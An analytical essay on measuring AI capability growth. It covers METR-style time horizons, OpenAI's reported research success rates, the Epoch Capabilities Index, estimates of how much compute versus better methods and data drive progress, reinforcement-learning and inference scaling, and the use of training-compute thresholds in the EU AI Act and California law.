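AI companies have begun to publish success rates for their own research work, which is a harder test than METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is close to METR's trend, but it was much shorter than the horizons METR measures.

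The results are less impressive at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the models' benchmark results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts. The two curves above are consistent with his findings, giving about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but this is only a rough check because the curves have to extend well below the shortest tasks in the data. It suggests that the agents improved a lot at tasks they sometimes complete but remained unreliable at short ones.

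Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR measures human times. Its professionals start without knowing the project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire could do in 2 hours, and an insider might need much less time. Naam mentions estimates that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. The type of work also matters, as OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

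*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can mark is weak evidence of how well models do such work.

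### Does compute predict the horizon?

METR's graph plots horizons against release dates, and compute was growing over the same years. One way to separate the two is to write

log₂ h = a × log₂ C + m × time + constant

where C is training compute, a is the number of horizon doublings from each doubling of compute, and m is the number of doublings a year from everything else, such as better methods. Fivefold yearly growth in compute, Epoch AI's figure for frontier language models, is 2.32 doublings a year. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore requires 2.32a + m = 3. Many pairs of a and m satisfy this, and a graph of leading models over time cannot distinguish between them.

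They give very different forecasts if compute slows down. Suppose it only doubles each year from now on, and a model with a 12-hour horizon has just appeared. The last column shows the wait for a horizon of 167 hours, which METR's original paper treats as a month of work:

| Cause of past growth | a | m | New doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1.29 | 0 | 9.3 months | 35 months |
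| Half compute | 0.65 | 1.5 | 5.6 months | 21 months |
| No compute | 0 | 3 | 4 months | 15 months |

The middle row is probably too optimistic, since researchers need compute to find better methods, and m would fall as well.

Some evidence counts against the first row. Training compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2020, while the horizon's doubling time has fallen from over six months to three or four. Steady compute growth cannot by itself explain this speedup unless each doubling of compute now lengthens the horizon more than it used to. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are more likely explanations, though both also use compute.

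METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and credits most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The index is not a time horizon, but Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on a similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

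As with ImageNet, estimating a and m properly for METR's time horizon would require models that lie off the common trend, such as small and large versions of one design released together.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

A LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, argued that people were reading far too much into METR's first graph. The line had few points, and it joined ordinary language models, whose horizons seemed to have levelled off at a few minutes around 2023, to reasoning models, which rely on more inference compute. If so, the line described two different processes, and there was little reason to expect it to stay straight. One reader replied that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither a reasoning model, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

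The sceptic said in the discussion that he would change his mind if METR's results held up. They did, with METR (2026) reporting that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper. In 2026 he added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of his post.

The note doesn't specify which claims he had given up. The later models resolve his complaint about too few points, and they are evidence against his expectation that progress was stalling. He had also doubted that AI could do an hour's worth of thinking on most practical questions. More points on METR's graph can't settle that, because they come from the same kind of task. The success rates from OpenAI's own research are more relevant, and by October 2026 its agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

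## One capability index set against compute

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, and only for models it has tested. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks and covers many more models. These include small and large versions of the same design, which help separate the effect of compute from that of time.

### A single scale for models and tests

A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near zero or both score near the maximum. Anson Ho and his co-authors explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* how they joined easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

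score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Ho's team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point. The team gave WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

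On this scale OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09, and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65. The formula therefore predicts WinoGrande scores of 89% and 93%. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 4, it gives

GPT-4.5: 4 × (2.09 − 2.4) = −1.24, a score of 22%

GPT-5: 4 × (2.65 − 2.4) = 1.00, a score of 73%

The same gap in capability produces a 4-point difference in scores on the easy test and a 51-point difference on the hard one, so a change in a single benchmark's score is a poor measure of how much models have improved.

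Epoch AI's published index uses the same method but rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Neither version uses release dates or training compute to estimate capability, so any correlation between capability and compute is not built into the method.

A single capability number misses models' particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variance on average.

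### Why benchmarks agree

The index only makes sense if benchmarks put models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (Epoch AI's note on its method swaps these two figures, and its count of the benchmarks varies between 15 and 17.)

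These figures are less impressive than they look, partly because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 about one time in nine. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. For example, if two benchmarks rank four new models in opposite orders, their correlation is −1. If we add six older models that do worse than all the new ones and that both benchmarks rank identically, the correlation across all ten models is 0.88, even though the benchmarks still rank the new models, the ones anyone would want to choose between, in opposite orders.

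Even where the agreement between tests is real, it has several possible causes. Models may have a general ability that helps with every test. Or developers may all be training on the same kinds of material, such as mathematics, code and exam questions, so that separate skills improve together. Compute could also be the cause, since a model trained with far more of it tends to do better at everything. This is compatible with the first explanation, because the extra compute may produce the general ability.

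Ho's team looked for signs that developers had trained for particular tests. They split benchmarks from 2024 and later into those on which a leading developer had ever reported a score and those on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. That is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. The result counts against severe gaming of the reported tests. It is weaker evidence about shared training material, because a model that has practised coding problems will do better on a coding benchmark whether or not its maker reports the score. In the experiment by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, benchmarks agreed more when models had equal practice, so differences in preparation seem to hide part of the common factor and can't fully explain it.

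The index also predicts METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. The fitted formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which gives 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and 3 hours for GPT-5. This is a useful check, because METR's tasks are much longer than most benchmark questions, although a program marks those tasks too.

### What ten times the compute adds

To compare capability with compute, Ho's team used the formula

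C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute in FLOP and ln is the natural logarithm. The number k measures how much capability extra compute brings, and b covers everything else, including better methods and better data.

As with ImageNet, a slope fitted to all models together would include some of the benefit of better methods, so the estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units. The leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold increase in compute adds as much as roughly eight months of progress.

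Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability a year later with less compute, by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Epoch AI reports that the compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year to the index. On these estimates, compute and all other factors combined have contributed about equally to the index's growth.

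The factor of 6 is very uncertain, because k is in the exponent. A small k means that compute helps little, so the formula has to credit more of the progress to efficiency:

| How Ho's team made the estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the first Llama family | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| k from Llama 2 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| k from Llama 3.1 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |
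| k from all models with a compute estimate | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Later models that match earlier ones with less compute | about 10 times | 2 to 400 |

The last method is the most direct, but it depends on very few models. Ho's team mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the compute. Converting that to a yearly rate would give a reduction in compute by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

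An Epoch AI newsletter on software progress also reviews other researchers' estimates. Most central estimates lie between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, and the writer's guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Even the low end is faster than the ImageNet result, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell about 1.7-fold a year. But a model trained specifically for benchmarks will look efficient on any measure built from benchmarks, so these figures probably exaggerate progress somewhat.

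### Better data, or methods that need scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency every year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks have similar designs. The Epoch AI newsletter credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that most of the gain came from data. Developers trained early models on raw web text. They now filter the text heavily, write artificial examples of the tasks they care about, and pay for more from specialist companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion.

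Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, shows how much the right data can reduce training compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. If researchers count only the small model's compute, part of the apparent gain in efficiency comes from compute they left out.

A rival explanation is that some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network for text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation, since none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. The explanation also fits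 Karpathy's experience with the miniature vision transformer, which did badly with the compute of a 1989 network. If it is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as compute increases, and progress credited to methods would slow down if growth in compute did.

The newsletter's writer thinks both explanations matter but isn't convinced that together they account for the measured gains. Capabilities also improved quickly in a year when the compute of leading models grew little, which favours the data explanation.

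### Developers and their "secret sauce"

If data and know-how matter this much, some developers should get more from the same compute than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Neil Thompson had also led the ImageNet study. The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, and the regression was

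ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term covers methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term is the "secret sauce". The remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or 2.2, so it would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. (The scores are adjusted so that guessing gives zero.)

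Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained 14%, and 47% was unexplained. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times less compute than one at the 10th to reach the same score. Predictions of an ordinary model's score from its compute would often be badly wrong.

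The weak result for compute comes partly from the sample. Most of the models are modified versions of about 200 base models, and Mertens and colleagues usually gave each version the compute of its base. Compute can't explain differences between versions with the same figure. Among 122 models from major developers, the share explained by compute rose to 45%.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses the more suitable question of how good a model can get after further training, given the compute used for its base model. These attainable scores followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On new data, the curve's calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a method that ignored compute. Compute may therefore be a better predictor of what a developer could achieve than of what a typical developer does achieve.

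Mertens and colleagues do find that compute dominates at the frontier, where it accounts for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. They compare the top model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the top model of their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to GPT-4.5 being unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

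This breakdown depends heavily on one uncertain number. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outsider's estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. Other estimates are much lower. A personal blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, puts GPT-4.5's compute at ten times GPT-4's. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that a further hundredfold increase after GPT-4 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, which implies about 10^25 for GPT-4 and so 10^26 for GPT-4.5. With that figure and the same regression, compute would contribute 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two thirds. This is a smaller share, though still the largest, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would almost disappear. The researchers also repeated their analysis without the outsider's estimates and still found compute dominant, but this meant leaving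 out the largest commercial models.

The "secret sauce" estimates also need careful interpretation. By this measure, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which rely heavily on synthetic data and scored several points lower when researchers replaced GSM8K with newly written problems. Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may come from training that prepared its models well for benchmark questions. On hard mathematics problems, the spread between models from the same developer was even wider, at a factor of 186, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had trained specially for mathematics.

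### GPT-5 did better with less

The study left out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained each earlier GPT generation with about 100 times the compute of the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, released about six months earlier.

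Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much less compute GPT-5 used than GPT-4.5. If it used half as much, Ho's formula predicts that the reduction would lower capability by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units. Half a year of better methods at the usual rate would add about 0.15, so GPT-5 should have scored about 2.1, almost level with GPT-4.5. It scored 2.65. The forecast would therefore have been too low by about 0.55, roughly what the leading models usually gain in a year.

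GPT-4.5 is easier to reconcile with the trend. With ten times GPT-4's compute, it should have gained 0.39 units from compute alone, and it gained 0.49. The blog post, which extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models, also found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend for its compute. But nearly two years of better methods should have added another 0.6, and they seem to have added very little. Ho's scale puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (nicknamed Claude 3.6 Sonnet) slightly below GPT-4.5, at 1.97, but Transformer quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was the worse of the two at coding. If so, a developer that wanted to sell a coding assistant would have been misled by relying on the single number.

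Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's improvement to post-training, which follows the pre-training stage where a model learns to predict text. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then reinforcement learning for reasoning made post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more time, experiments and training tasks than it had, and competitors were catching up.

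The result also depends on what counts as training compute. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Compute may therefore have predicted progress if the measure includes everything used to develop a model. But outsiders rarely have that figure for a single model, and they can't use it to forecast a score.

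### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason better and makes longer reasoning worthwhile. Longer reasoning requires more inference compute every time someone uses the model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to measure how much training compute and inference compute each contribute.

His main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against reinforcement learning compute and against inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is roughly half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold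 increases. Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A later graph for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy on a version of AIME rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

The early gains were nonetheless cheap, because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning begins at a hundredth of pre-training compute, the costs grow like this:

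| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pre-training compute | Total training compute, as a multiple of pre-training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Ord thinks the move from o1 to o3 resembled the step to the second row. Someone who looked only at total training compute would have expected almost no progress, because that total barely changed. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. From there, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is expensive. Ord combines his ratio with estimates of how pre-training trades off against inference, and calculates that a gain like that between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concludes that longer reasoning is the only kind of scaling left, and that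 customers will have to pay for it with every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but disputes how long the added cost will last. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

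Epoch AI also points out that Ord read his slopes from a few points on graphs whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and that the slope depends on the training method. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. This is a serious objection to the figure of 10,000, and an even stronger one to the million that Ord derived from it. It is a weaker objection to his view of the frontier. Existing capabilities may quickly become cheaper while the newest ones remain expensive, because harder tasks often need more steps.

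Both sides agree that a reasoning model's score depends on how much pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference it has had, and that each has a different effect. For forecasting, this matters more than their disagreement. Researchers usually count training compute as the sum of pre-training and reinforcement learning, which leaves out inference. GPT-5's figure of 2.65 is for high reasoning effort, so some of its lead over GPT-4.5 comes from inference compute.

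### A scale without a natural unit

All of this treats gaps on the index as real amounts of capability. Critics object that the index has no natural unit. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap on the index comes from the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose.

Ho's team replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864), so the data don't show which curve is right. The two curves imply different gains in capability from the same scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the straight line implies that rising from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as rising from 73% to 96%. Under the S-curve, the second rise takes more than twice as much.

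The choice of scale also determines whether the same models' progress looks linear or exponential. A gain of 0.55 units every year is a straight line on the index, but the formula for time horizons converts it to a 7.6-fold increase every year.

Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. It compares the index to an IQ test. The comparison is fair, but nobody can show that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145, and the index has the same limitation. A further difficulty with AI is that people keep writing new benchmarks to separate the latest models. The formula can distinguish better models from harder tests only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape.

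This objection matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Ho's team found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but the speed-up could be larger or smaller on a scale stretched differently. Their method also falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations that had none. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but this is only partly independent support because time horizons have their own scale problem.

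Comparisons at equal capability depend much less on the choice of scale. If a new model matches an old one using a tenth of the compute, stretching the capability scale doesn't change that. Estimates from such pairs therefore don't need a natural unit, although they also have the widest range. The factor of 6 does depend on the scale, because it assumes that k stays the same from small models to large ones.

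### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on developers of models below the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

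As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. If it falls threefold a year, the same capability takes 1.1 × 10²⁴. In either case, new models with that capability would fall well below a threshold of 10²⁵. As compute gets cheaper, more models also cross the threshold despite being far less capable than the best models of their day. Lawmakers can change the threshold, but the efficiency estimates are too uncertain to determine how far to move it each year.

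Compute also predicts any one model's capability only roughly. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found within developers applied to Ho's scale, two models trained with the same 10²⁵ FLOP could differ by 0.6 units, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Distillation makes compute a less reliable guide, because a small model can gain ability from a large one whose compute is left out of the small model's total. The preamble to the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute used to produce synthetic data.

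Inference compute is harder to fit into such a law because customers decide how much to use after the model is on sale. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that a shift from pre-training to inference could profoundly affect AI governance, and that the effects depend on where the inference happens. A developer might sell longer reasoning to the public or use it inside the company to train the next model. A threshold based only on the final training run would not count the inference compute in either case.

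Compute is still useful to a regulator because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Benchmark scores arrive only afterwards and depend on the harness, the scoring rule and how much the model was trained on similar tasks. The most capable models have also used a great deal of compute, although the model that used the most has not always been the best. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, but as a leading model it was probably still above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's presumption would have covered both. A threshold can work reasonably well for deciding which developers have to test their models and report the results. It is much less suited to deciding which of those models is the most dangerous, or to judging that a model just below the threshold is safe.
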